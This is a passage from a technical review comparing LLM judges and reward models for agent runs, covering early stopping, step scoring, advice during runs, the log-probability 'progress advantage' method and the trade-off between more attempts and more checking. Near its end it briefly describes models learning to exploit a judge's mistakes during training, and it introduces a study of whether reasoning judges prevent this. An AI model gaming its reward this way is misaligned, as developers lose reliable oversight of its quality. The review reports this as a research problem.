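That saving leaves out the cost of preparing the criteria. This involves running the agent on every training task, testing the results and paying for GPT-5.6 Sol to write and revise the criteria. Yao and colleagues give a formula for this cost but no total. A team can spread the cost over many agents trained on the same tasks, but might save nothing if it trains only one. Training also still requires tests, since the criteria come from test results.

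The 1.9-point lead is also uncertain. The team split the benchmark into training and test tasks in three ways and trained one agent per method on each split. The reported margins of error, about one point for each average, cover only the variation from testing the same trained agents repeatedly. Retraining the agents could change the result by more than that.

During training, the judge put 60.9% of pairs in the same order as the tests, compared with about 50% for guessing. Even a judge that always picked the beginning with the better chance of success would disagree with the tests fairly often. If two runs have a 0.6 and a 0.4 chance of success and exactly one succeeds, the run with the better chance is the one that succeeds in 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of cases. The low agreement may therefore come partly from luck later in the runs and partly from the judge's mistakes.

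Stopping even earlier saved more steps but removed most of the benefit. On one of the splits, agents trained on the first 10 steps solved 48.1% of test tasks, compared with 48.3% for 20 steps, 49.8% for 30 and 52.7% for 40. In a sample of the untrained agent's runs, the median first edit came at step 22 and the median first check of an edit at step 28. A judge at step 10 or 20 can therefore often evaluate only the agent's exploration.

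### ByteDance: choosing the next step

A judge can also improve training data by choosing among possible next steps. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Thinking as the judge while collecting runs from a 36-billion-parameter coding agent. At each step, the agent proposed three or five actions, the judge picked one, and the software carried out only that action. The team kept a run for training only if its final change passed the tests.

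The same four criteria apply to every task, each with a weight of 0.25:

- following a sensible workflow, such as reproducing the bug and running tests
- gaining useful information
- using earlier findings to plan ahead
- avoiding errors and loops

The judge also receives the correct fix, which helps it recognise useful exploration. This works for collecting training data, but not for an issue that nobody has fixed yet.

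Training on 500 successful runs collected without the judge raised the share of SWE-bench Verified that the agent solved from 28.0% to 36.6%. With the judge choosing among three actions at each step, the agent solved 39.3%, and with five actions, 42.6%. In another version, the agent wrote and carried out three alternative segments of five steps each, the judge chose among them after seeing the results, and the agent solved 40.5%.

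A judge can help improve an agent that is better at coding than the judge is. The team started with an agent that solved 48.0% of the tasks, compared with 43% for the judge. Training with the judge's choices raised the agent to 50.6%, while training on successful runs alone lowered it to 46.8%.

Huang and colleagues don't report the cost of judging, but their procedure implies the number of calls. Runs collected for training had at most 20 steps, so judging every step takes up to 20 calls. With five-step segments, a 20-step run has four rounds. The judge compares three segments in pairs in each of the first three rounds, which takes three calls per round and nine in total, and the tests decide the last round. But the agent has to carry out 60 steps to produce the 20-step run. Both versions use extra compute on the run itself, because some of the actions or segments are discarded. *SWE-TRACE*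 (2026) describes a similar system in which one judge with written criteria guides both training and the search for a solution.

### Stopping a run with nothing to compare it with

Most coding agents in everyday use make a single attempt, so there are no sibling runs to compare. A judge could still save compute by stopping the attempt if it looks likely to fail. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, work out when this pays. Three quantities matter:

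- g, the share of the agent's total cost that stopping avoids
- m, the judge's cost as a share of that same total
- r, the share of successful runs that the judge stops by mistake

Stopping multiplies the cost per solved task by

(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

so it saves money only if g is greater than m + r.

A good judge can still raise the cost per solved task. Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor in the study, but using it to check Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs on SWE-bench Verified cost 44.9% as much as the runs themselves. Stopping runs early saved 16.0% of the total run cost and lost 4.3% of the successes. The formula gives (1 − 0.160 + 0.449) / (1 − 0.043) ≈ 1.35, so each solved task cost 35% more than without the judge. On harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the agent's runs cost more and half of them failed, the same judge reduced the cost per solved task by 26.5%.

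Liang and colleagues propose a much cheaper judge, made of five models with about 7 billion parameters each and trained on the outcomes of earlier runs. It checks the three most recent steps, first at step 5 and then every three steps, and outputs a probability rather than text. Checking 425 runs of GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.44. The runs themselves cost $28.44, and checking them with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20. The small judge stopped about six of the 119 failing runs and about three of the 306 that would have succeeded, which cut the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On SWE-bench Pro the saving was 24.2%, but the judge also stopped 27.8% of the runs that would have succeeded.

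The study's cost estimates use the full price for cached input. Actual caching discounts would lower the agent's cost on long runs, so stopping them early would save less.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

A judge can predict failure well without any information about how a run is going, because some tasks are harder than others. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two Django issues that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A program that scores each attempt by its task's average success rate can only guess between two attempts at the same issue, but across all 20 runs it will, on average, rank a successful run above a failed one in 90% of pairs.

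The standard measure is AUC, the share of pairs of one successful and one failed run that a predictor orders correctly, with ties counting as half. The team found that early in a run, predictors comparing attempts at the same task had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.55. With a fixed token budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile only at an AUC of about 0.84 to 0.93. Predicting which tasks are hard was more useful, because it helped decide how to allocate compute before runs started.

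Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, reached a similar conclusion from 147,002 runs. After 20,000 tokens, their predictors, including a fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters, were no better than chance at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task. The team also calculated the effect that stopping low-scoring runs at that point and starting again would have had. Continuing the original run solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 combinations of settings. With one agent and a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks, compared with 20.7% for restarting. A restart discards the exploration already done and leaves less of the budget for the new attempt.

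These findings seem to conflict with CER's success at 20 steps, since CER has to tell runs of the same task apart. But CER uses a much larger judge that compares eight runs side by side and has lessons from past mistakes, while the small model in *Continue or Restart?* scored each run separately from at most 4,096 tokens of text. CER also never restarts a task, so the chosen run keeps all its work. No study has tested both judges on the same runs, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

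Stopping a single run early is also more useful if the agent can keep its work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a 0.6-billion-parameter model as a monitor to stop runs of Qwen3.6-27B, then let the agent's next attempt reuse the earlier code changes. With the monitor's threshold set so that it would wrongly stop a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, the success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, compared with 66.8% when the agent restarted from nothing. The improvement required 43.8% more tokens than a single attempt. When the monitor was used only to stop runs, with the rate of wrong stops set to 5%, it saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens across four agents.

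An agent can also predict its own success, without a separate judge. In *BAGEN* (2026), the software stops a run when the agent predicts that it can't finish. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

Longer tasks make early stopping riskier because success can come late. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models three hours for each of 77 computer tasks and checked progress every half hour. Of the successes, 42% came after the first hour and 21% after the second. The timing depended heavily on the agent. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 tasks, 34 of them in the first hour, while Tencent's hy4 took a median of 121 minutes, largely because each of its steps was slow. A stopping rule tuned on Astra's running times would end many of hy4's runs before they succeeded.

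### SWE-PRM: giving advice during a run

A judge can point out a struggling agent's mistakes instead of stopping the run. *When Agents Go Astray* (Gandhi et al., 2025) introduced SWE-PRM, in which a strong language model checks the agent's recent work at intervals against a list of common mistakes and adds written feedback to the agent's instructions.

Wang and colleagues tested SWE-PRM on three newer agents, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks each agent solved and the added cost per task.

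| Agent | Without advice | With advice | Added cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 52.4% | $0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 63.4% | $0.12 |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.0% | $0.12 |

For the smallest agent, paying $0.15 per task for a gain of 4.2 points works out to about $3.60 per extra solved task. For Gemma the figure would be $15, although a gain of 0.8 points on 100 test tasks, with five runs each, could easily be chance. With Qwen3.6-27B, the developer would pay more and solve fewer tasks.

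Wang and colleagues suggest that advice from a much stronger model helps a weak agent but disrupts the reasoning of a capable one. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, so a current model might give Qwen3.6-27B better advice, but it could also cost more. Unlike CER, SWE-PRM has no unfinished attempts to discard, so its fee is worth paying only if the advice shortens the run or helps the agent solve more tasks.

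## Search and tool-using agents: shorter records and cheaper scorers

When an agent answers questions by searching the web, its record grows quickly because each page it opens can add thousands of tokens, most of them irrelevant. So that a judge doesn't have to reread it all after every step, developers have given the judge a summary, trained scorers that output a number without generating text, or used the agent's own probabilities instead of a judge.

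### PRInTS: one model that summarises and scores

In *PRINTS*, Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that keeps an up-to-date summary of a search agent's run and scores possible next steps. At each point the agent proposes four steps, each with some reasoning and a tool call such as a web search. The model scores each one from −4 to 4, and the software carries out the highest-scoring step.

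The scores stand for information gain, which here means the change in the agent's chance of reaching the right answer. To measure it, the team had the agent Qwen3-32B finish the task eight times from the point after a step and counted the correct answers:

gain = (share correct after the step − share correct before it) × 4

This is progress as a change in value, stretched so that the largest possible gain is 4.

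In one training question, the agent had to name the city where the director of a documentary about Frank Zappa took part in an event in July 1965. The agent found the director, Alex Winter, but thought the date didn't fit his age. Winter was born in London in July 1965, so the event was presumably his birth. From the point where the agent doubted the date, it reached the right answer half the time. After a step that searched for Winter's birth date, it succeeded in seven of eight runs, a gain of (0.875 − 0.5) × 4 = 1.5. After a step that assumed the question was mistaken and looked up a different film, it never succeeded, a gain of −2.

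Eight runs give only a rough measurement. When the true chance is near 50%, the measured share is typically off by about 0.18, and a gain calculated from two such shares is off by about one point. The training method allows for this. The model writes out its criteria and an analysis before each score, and GRPO rewards it both for accuracy and for putting pairs of steps in the right order:

reward = 1 − |true gain − predicted gain| / 8 + w × (+1 for the right order, −1 for the wrong order)

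The weight w is the difference between the two measured gains, divided by 8, so a pair gets little weight if the eight runs show nearly the same gain for both steps. For the Zappa pair, w is 3.5/8 ≈ 0.44. If the model gives the birth-date search a score of 1, it earns 0.94 for accuracy. That reward rises by 0.44 if the model scored the other step lower and falls by 0.44 if it scored that step higher.

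The model also learned to summarize the run by imitating summaries written by Qwen3-32B. Each summary combines the previous one with the latest tool result and the current step. It lists confirmed facts, open questions, hypotheses and earlier tool calls. The scorer's input is the question, this summary, the latest tool result and the proposed step, so it stays short as the run grows.

The table shows average accuracy on three sets of research questions, FRAMES, GAIA and WebWalkerQA, except that the team tested Gemini on GAIA alone.

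| Agent | No scorer | Best other scoring method | PRInTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.5% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 62.9% | 64.2% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% | 41.5% | 44.0% |

The training signal seems to account for much of the gain. When Lee and colleagues asked an untrained model of the same size how close the agent was to an answer, Qwen3-32B's accuracy barely changed, at 29.7%. With a scorer trained on the same data, but with each step labelled only as effective or ineffective, accuracy was 31.0%. In a smaller test that left out the hardest questions and WebWalkerQA, training on accuracy alone gave 44.2% and training on order alone gave 43.1%. Combining the two gave 46.2%, and weighting the pairs raised this to 47.2%.

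The same test varied what the scorer read. The agent averaged 47.2% when the scorer read the summary and 39.5% when it read the whole record. Some of that gap may come from the unfamiliar input, since the scorer had learned to work from summaries and the team doesn't mention retraining it for raw records. But the average was also higher with the last two raw steps (44.1%) than with the last four (39.9%), which suggests that the extra text itself distracted the scorer. On FRAMES, the agent did better when the scorer read the last two steps (61.0%) than when it read the summary (58.7%).

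Rewarding information gain can also keep an agent from finishing. On the middle level of GAIA, accuracy rose as the agent proposed up to eight candidate steps at a time, then fell at sixteen. With sixteen candidates, the scorer increasingly picked steps that resolved some remaining uncertainty instead of steps that gave the correct answer, and the agent kept searching until it reached its step limit.

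The scorer needs an eighth as many operations per token as an agent running Qwen3-32B, but more than Tongyi DeepResearch, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The scorer also writes an analysis of all four proposals at every step. Lee and colleagues don't report how many tokens this takes, so the grading ratio is unknown. Labelling took a lot of compute too, because each of the 2,294 training pairs required eight continuations for each of two steps. That comes to about 36,700 partial runs by a 32-billion-parameter agent, not counting the pairs the team discarded.

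### Long inputs and wrong verdicts

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect of length outside agent runs. Judges saw a question, a text and two answers, and had to pick the better answer. With texts under 1,000 tokens, most judges did well, and one with 70 billion parameters was right almost every time when the text was a single document. At around 4,000 tokens, all four judges fell below the 50% expected from guessing. An 8-billion-parameter model did nearly as well on long texts as the 70-billion-parameter ones.

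One large model scored 0% on a reasoning task at 128,000 tokens. Unusable answers could explain this below-chance score. With long inputs, the judges often failed to follow the required answer format, and some gave explanations that contradicted their verdicts.

Extending the models' context windows improved their results on long texts but worsened them on short ones. Tang and colleagues had more success with a method that uses condensed text to label training data. They picked out the relevant passages, had a strong model judge the answers from those passages alone, and then restored the rest of the text to make long training examples with reliable labels. After training on these examples and a second stage that rewarded consistent explanations, an 8-billion-parameter judge's score on the full benchmark rose from 31.3% to 43.9%, compared with 40.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37.5% for guessing.

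The exact lengths are out of date for strong judges. GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments about subgoals, for example, closely matched people's on the much longer records of the OSWorld-Pro benchmark. For judges like this, the reason to condense records is more to save money than to improve accuracy. Small judges, which developers would choose to save compute, are more likely to gain accuracy as well.

### Two screens and a summary

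The judge in Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, works from even less. For an agent operating a computer, it receives a summary of the earlier actions, the two most recent screens and the action between them. It reasons about whether the action helped and answers +1 or −1, three times over. In the household game ALFWorld, it gets a summary of earlier actions and their consequences. The reward for a step is

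step reward = outcome of the run (+1 or −1) + average of the three verdicts

A step with verdicts of +1, +1 and −1 earns 1.33 in a successful run and −0.67 in a failed one.

Each screen appears in two judgments, once as the result of an action and once as the starting point of the next. With three verdicts per action, the judge processes each screen six times, or twice if it reads the input once for all three verdicts. These counts don't depend on the length of the run. On computer tasks, the judge and the agent both have 8 billion parameters. In ALFWorld, the judge has 14 billion and the agent 7 billion, so the judge uses twice as much compute per token.

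The judge also learns during training. Its reward for each verdict is the step reward multiplied by the verdict, so in the successful run above, a +1 gets 1.33 and a −1 gets −1.33. Because the verdicts can at most cancel the outcome, the outcome always determines which verdict training favours. If the judge correctly rejects a useless step in a successful run, training makes it more likely to accept that step. The method can still work on average, because bad steps are more common in failed runs.

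In ALFWorld, the untrained judge agreed with a stronger model about individual steps only 47.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Training the judge raised agreement to 52.4%, or to 56.4% when the software also adjusted task difficulty. The agent's success rate rose from 39.0% before training to 51.1% with a fixed judge, 55.6% with a judge that was also trained, and 60.2% when the software adjusted task difficulty too.

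Wang and colleagues also trained agents on the improved judge's verdicts alone, and these agents did better than agents rewarded only for the outcome. But the judge had itself learned from outcomes, so a developer would still need a way to check outcomes before training the judge. The experiments don't compare the summary with a fuller record, so they show that a judge with a short input can be useful, but not whether it would do better with a longer one.

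### What a bad summary leaves out

Suppose the agent in the Zappa example "remembers" that Winter was born in 1969, and the summary lists this as a confirmed fact. The scorer can't tell that the date came from the agent's memory rather than a search result, so dropping Winter looks sensible and checking his birth date looks like a wasted step. The error also lasts, because each new summary starts from the previous one. To prevent this, the PRInTS instructions tell the model to separate confirmed facts from hypotheses and not to invent missing information, but Lee and colleagues don't measure how often the summaries are wrong.

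Omissions are harder to notice. If a summary merges five nearly identical searches into "searched for the director", a sixth search looks reasonable. When an agent operates a computer, the summary may record that it saved a file but leave out the error message that followed, and the last two screens may no longer show the error.

PRInTS learns to summarize only by imitating another model's summaries, so its training doesn't directly reward a summary for keeping what the scorer will need. Even so, replacing its summaries with ones from Qwen3-32B, a model eight times larger, lowered average accuracy from 47.2% to 42.9%. The scorer in that test was trained only to score, so the drop may come from the scorer, the summaries or the mismatch between them.

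### AgentPRM: training a scorer on whole runs

AgentPRM, trained by Xi and colleagues, is a scalar reward model. It outputs only a number, so it uses no compute to generate text. The small judges in NetHack also output only a number, but they were trained on a large model's ratings, while AgentPRM is trained on whether runs succeeded.

Its output is what the team calls promise, the chance of success after an action. Progress is the change in promise from one action to the next, and the training penalises errors in both:

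loss = ½ × (error in promise)² + (error in progress)²

In the earlier example of an agent that must log in before posting a comment, opening the login page raised the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7. One model might predict 0.5 and 0.6, and another 0.5 and 0.8. Both are off by 0.1 at each point, so their promise errors are equal. Only the progress term distinguishes them, because the first model estimates progress at 0.1 and the second correctly estimates it at 0.3.

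To get labels without restarting the agent after every step, as PRInTS does, Xi and colleagues collect 16 complete runs of each task and add no further runs. The method, known as temporal-difference learning, combines the final outcome with the model's own current estimates. Leaving out any discount for delay, the label for a step is

label = estimate after this step + 0.95 × next change + 0.95² × the change after that + …

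where the real outcome replaces the last estimate. Suppose the model estimates 0.5 after the second-to-last step and the run then succeeds. The label is 0.5 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.975. If the run had failed, it would be 0.025. As the estimates improve, so do the labels, and the model trains on them again.

Labelling by restarts used 1.9 times as many tokens on the shopping site WebShop, where runs had at most 6 rounds, and 2.8 times as many in BabyAI, a grid game where runs had at most 20. Running 16 continuations from every step of a T-step run would take roughly T/2 times as much play as 16 whole runs, or about 500 times as much at 1,000 steps.

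AgentPRM's method also has difficulty at that length, because the outcome's direct weight in a step's label shrinks by 5% for each step between the two. That weight is 0.36 at 20 steps but about 0.0000002 at 300, so labels early in a Pokémon errand would depend almost entirely on the model's estimates for nearby steps. Information about the outcome would reach those early labels only after many rounds of training.

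The table shows the results when AgentPRM guided a 3-billion-parameter agent's search. The search kept eight partial runs at a time and tried eight next actions from each. TextCraft is a text game based on Minecraft recipes. The BabyAI figures are average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Scorer | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one run | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Trained to predict the outcome | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
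| Trained on promise alone | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

A wider search gives a scorer more chances to pick something it overrates. When the team doubled both numbers from four to eight, the promise-only scorer's result on WebShop fell from 59.0 to 54.5, while AgentPRM's rose from 72.5 to 76.0. This kind of search also requires copying the environment at each branch, which is easy in a text game but usually impossible on a live website.

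Xi and colleagues report that AgentPRM is more than eight times as compute-efficient as the other scorers, because an agent that uses it to choose among complete attempts needs far fewer attempts to reach the same success rate. The comparison counts compute at test time but not the runs used for labelling. They also used AgentPRM in reinforcement learning, where the agent improved more steadily than with the other scorers. But each run's reward was the score of its last step, so the experiment doesn't test rewards for progress along the way.

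### Progress advantage: using the agent's own probabilities

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, do without a judge. The team scores an action by how far reinforcement learning has moved its probability from where it stood in the model that training started from, called the reference model:

score = log(probability under the trained agent / probability under the reference)

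They call this progress advantage. It needs no labels and no training beyond what the agent has already had.

To see why it can measure an advantage, take a single position. Let Q(a) be the expected future reward after action a, including the effect of whatever the environment might reply. Many training methods maximise reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the reference. At this position, the best probabilities π maximise

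Σ π(a) × [Q(a) − β log(π(a) / π_ref(a))]

subject to adding up to 1. The solution is

π*(a) = π_ref(a) × e^(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

β log(π*(a) / π_ref(a)) = Q(a) − β log Z

If we substitute this into the square brackets above, the bracketed expression equals β log Z for every action. Its average is the value V of the position, so V also equals β log Z. The right-hand side is then Q(a) − V, the advantage of the action.

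Suppose the agent in the Zappa example can either check Winter's birth date, which leads to success 80% of the time, or drop him, which leads to success 20% of the time. The reference model gives these actions probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and β is 0.5. Then

- Z = 0.2 × e^1.6 + 0.8 × e^0.4 ≈ 2.18, so V = 0.5 × log 2.18 ≈ 0.39
- the trained probabilities are about 0.454 for checking and 0.546 for dropping
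- checking scores 0.5 × log(0.454 / 0.2) ≈ 0.41, which equals 0.8 − 0.39
- dropping scores 0.5 × log(0.546 / 0.8) ≈ −0.19, which equals 0.2 − 0.39

The trained agent would still usually drop Winter, but checking correctly gets the higher score because training made it likelier. The value here subtracts the penalty, so it differs slightly from the one defined at the start. As a result, the scores average slightly above zero during the agent's usual play (about 0.08 in this example). Adding them up would favour long runs, so averaging them is often better.

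The derivation assumes that training reached the best possible solution and that the reference is the exact model training started from. Outsiders can rarely check either assumption, and developers usually publish only an early base model. Oh and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference matters by training their own agent on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. With the true reference, selecting by score found a successful attempt among 128 for every puzzle. With the base model instead, it beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points.

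Some training methods limit how far probabilities can move instead of applying a penalty. These limits provably keep the agent close to the reference, but closeness alone doesn't make the log-ratio equal an advantage.

### Wins and losses against trained reward models

In the main test, two agents made eight attempts at each task, and each scoring method picked one attempt. The table compares progress advantage with the best of three general-purpose trained reward models in each row. The single run always takes the most likely next token, while the eight attempts involve some randomness.

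| Tasks | Agent | Single run | Average attempt | Best trained model | Progress advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (BFCLv4) | Gemma4-4B | 19.0% | 17.5% | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| Tool calls (BFCLv4) | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.5% | 38.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | Gemma4-4B | 32.0% | 41.6% | 43.0% | 45.0% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.0% | 26.4% | 33.0% | 42.0% |
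| Office, bank and travel tasks (AgentDojo) | Gemma4-4B | 48.5% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 43.3% |
| Office, bank and travel tasks (AgentDojo) | Qwen3.5-9B | 94.8% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 91.8% |
| Airline customer service | Gemma4-4B | 34.0% | 34.5% | 30.0% | 48.0% |
| Airline customer service | Qwen3.5-9B | 60.0% | 64.8% | 64.0% | 72.0% |

Progress advantage did better in five comparisons, tied in one, and did worse by one percentage point in each of two others. On AgentDojo, a single run did better than any of the scoring methods and cost far less.

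These figures overstate the method's performance, because the team tried 25 rules for combining token scores into one score for a run and reported the best rule for each row. With only 50 to 200 tasks per set, some of those rules will have looked good by chance. Progress advantage still had the best average rank when the team used one rule for all eight rows, but they picked that rule using the same results.

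A separate test used the scores to predict whether customer-service runs had succeeded. Given the same 25 options, progress advantage reached an average AUC of 0.73 and the agent's plain log-probabilities reached 0.68, so comparing the two models helps, but less than the headline results suggest. Progress advantage did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a written judge on airline tasks, with an average AUC of 0.78 to 0.64. It did clearly worse on retail tasks, staying below 0.70 while the judge reached 0.82.

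Oh and colleagues trained their own version of AgentPRM for WebShop. It picked a successful attempt 33% of the time, compared with 35% for progress advantage, while the average attempt succeeded 31% of the time. With only 100 tasks, these differences are too small to rank the methods.

### Two models to run and the same blind spots

Progress advantage requires the agent and the reference model to process the record once each, without generating any text. Because the two models are the same size, the grading ratio is about 2, or about 1 if the software saved the agent's probabilities during the run. Both models have to fit in memory, which takes about 36 GB for Qwen3.5-9B instead of 18 GB. The prediction test used only the last 16,384 tokens of each record, so the method hasn't yet been shown to work on very long runs.

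Users of a closed model such as Claude can't normally obtain its reference model. A lab could run the method on its own models, and an outsider could score a closed agent's transcript with an open pair. Oh and colleagues tried something similar by scoring Qwen runs with the smaller Gemma pair. The AUC was 0.75 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.73 for Qwen3-14B, about the same as when those models scored their own runs. A smaller pair also lowers the grading ratio.

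Using another model's probabilities may also help with the method's main weakness, which is that an agent scoring itself repeats its own mistakes. The Q in the derivation is the reward used in training. If that reward was higher for confident answers than for checked ones, training made confident answers more likely, and progress advantage will score them highly. If neither the agent nor its reference has learned that a birth date is worth checking, the ratio between their probabilities can't show that it is.

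## Whether extra compute is better spent on grading or on more attempts

A developer with spare compute can run the agent again or grade its existing attempts more carefully. Most experiments that compare these options with equal compute use short answers to maths and science questions. Their results don't carry over directly to an agent that plays for hours, because a new attempt at a short question takes far fewer tokens than a long run, and attempts with the same final answer can be counted as votes for that answer.

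### Voting against checking

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared two uses of a fixed budget. Majority voting samples many solutions and returns the most common answer, without a judge. The alternative samples fewer solutions, has a generative reward model write several checks of each, and returns the solution with the highest average score. With S solutions, V checks per solution, and checks λ times as long as solutions, the cost is

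C = S × (1 + λV)

and λV is the grading ratio. In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions, and a fine-tuned copy wrote checks that could be twice as long (λ = 2). One solution with 32 checks then costs as much as 65 unchecked solutions.

Counting only solutions, checking looked efficient, because with 32 checks each it matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. Counting all the compute, it needed eight times as much as voting to reach the same accuracy. The pattern was similar for other models and questions:

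| Model and questions | Compute to match voting | Compute to beat voting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school competition maths | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, school competition maths | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, school competition maths | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 (harder maths) | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |

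Checking wins on large budgets because voting stops improving. In the main test that happened at about 128 solutions.

Singhi and colleagues find that when a developer does use a judge, the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the budget, that means about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B, so the number of solutions grew faster than the number of checks per solution in all three cases.

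The compute required depends heavily on the quality of the judge. Good results usually took at least 32 checks per solution, which suggests that single checks were unreliable. Without fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter judge needed up to 16 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. A current model might need far fewer checks.

### Cheaper and stronger checkers

Later work confirms that written checks take a lot of compute. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model answer each AIME 2025 question 32 times. Checking each solution once with a generative judge of the same size took over 50% more compute than writing the solutions. Using a scalar reward model with 1.5 billion parameters instead added only 2% to the compute for writing them.

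Choosing the solution with the highest scalar score gave 60.8% accuracy, below the 66.6% from voting. Combining the scores with the vote gave 69.1%. This combination was more accurate than the generative judge up to the compute needed to generate about 35 solutions, above which the generative judge became more accurate.

A judge stronger than the model it grades can be worth the extra compute on a much smaller budget. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had small models answer each question four times and called a stronger model only when the answers differed. On three sets of questions, this scored 3.5 to 5.9 percentage points higher than voting and used 44% to 100% more compute, enough for two to four more attempts per question. When the small models checked their own answers in the same way, they scored 2.2 to 3.3 points lower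 than voting.

Agrawal and colleagues also give a condition for letting a judge overrule a vote. The judge's evidence has to favour the minority answer by more than the vote favours the majority:

P(evidence | correct) / P(evidence | wrong) > odds of the majority answer / odds of the minority answer

Suppose answers with three votes out of four are right 75% of the time (odds of 3) and answers with one vote are right 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). The judge's approval justifies choosing the one-vote answer over the majority answer only if the judge is more than 12 times as likely to approve it when it is right as when it is wrong.

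Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, argues that no fixed split works everywhere. A rule based on Singhi's exponents came within 0.05 points of the best split on one set of maths questions but fell 1.2 points short on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In another maths test it lost about 12 points, mainly because it led to the choice of a model too large for small budgets. Iyengar instead measures the models and the judge on a small labelled sample and calculates the split from the results. This method came within 0.8 points of the best choice in every setting.

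### Asking the same judge again

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) tested how much a judge gains from repeated judgments. They trained a 27-billion-parameter judge to write its own criteria, criticise each answer and score it from 1 to 10, then sampled several judgments and added up the scores. If three judgments score answers A and B at 7 and 7, 8 and 6, and 6 and 7, the totals are 21 and 20, so the sum can separate answers that one judgment scored equally. In a second version, they used a scalar model to estimate which judgments were sound and added up only the better half.

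The table shows how often the judge picked the best answer, averaged over several benchmarks.

| Judgments sampled | All added up | Better half added up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

Without the filter, the first seven added judgments raised the score by about 0.4 points each, and the next 24 by about 0.02 each. Part of the early gain only makes up for the lower score of a single sampled judgment. When the judge always chose its most likely next token, a single judgment scored 69.9%, and eight sampled judgments beat that by only 0.7 points, or 2.1 with the filter.

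On one of the benchmarks, 32 judgments from the small judge were about as accurate as one from DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and eight filtered judgments were more accurate than DeepSeek-V3's. Repeated judgments from the small judge take less memory here, but more compute. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, so if the judgments are equally long, 32 from the small judge take about 23 times as many operations as one from DeepSeek-V3.

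More votes help only if the errors differ between votes. Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts drawn at random from eight language-model judges. On maths questions, the majority accepted 95.5% of the correct answers, up from 93.1%, but also 53.4% of the wrong ones, up from 50.7%. The share of questions answered correctly hardly changed, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, the judges' errors were less alike, and using nine verdicts added 1.2 points when there were four answers to choose from and 4.8 points when there were 64.

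Having a model look for specific errors may improve grading more than adding votes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares voting, with up to 64 votes, to a method in which a model proposes specific errors and then checks whether each one is real. At equal token budgets, voting never caught more of the wrong solutions than this method did.

### Training against a judge

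A judge used in training changes how the model writes, unlike one that only chooses between finished answers. The model learns to write whatever the judge scores highly, including answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using a judge that reasons in writing prevents this exploitation.

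They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge to score answers to general requests from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave only a score, while others also learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. They then trained three small language models with GRPO, using the smaller judges' scores as rewards, and had the reference judge score the results.

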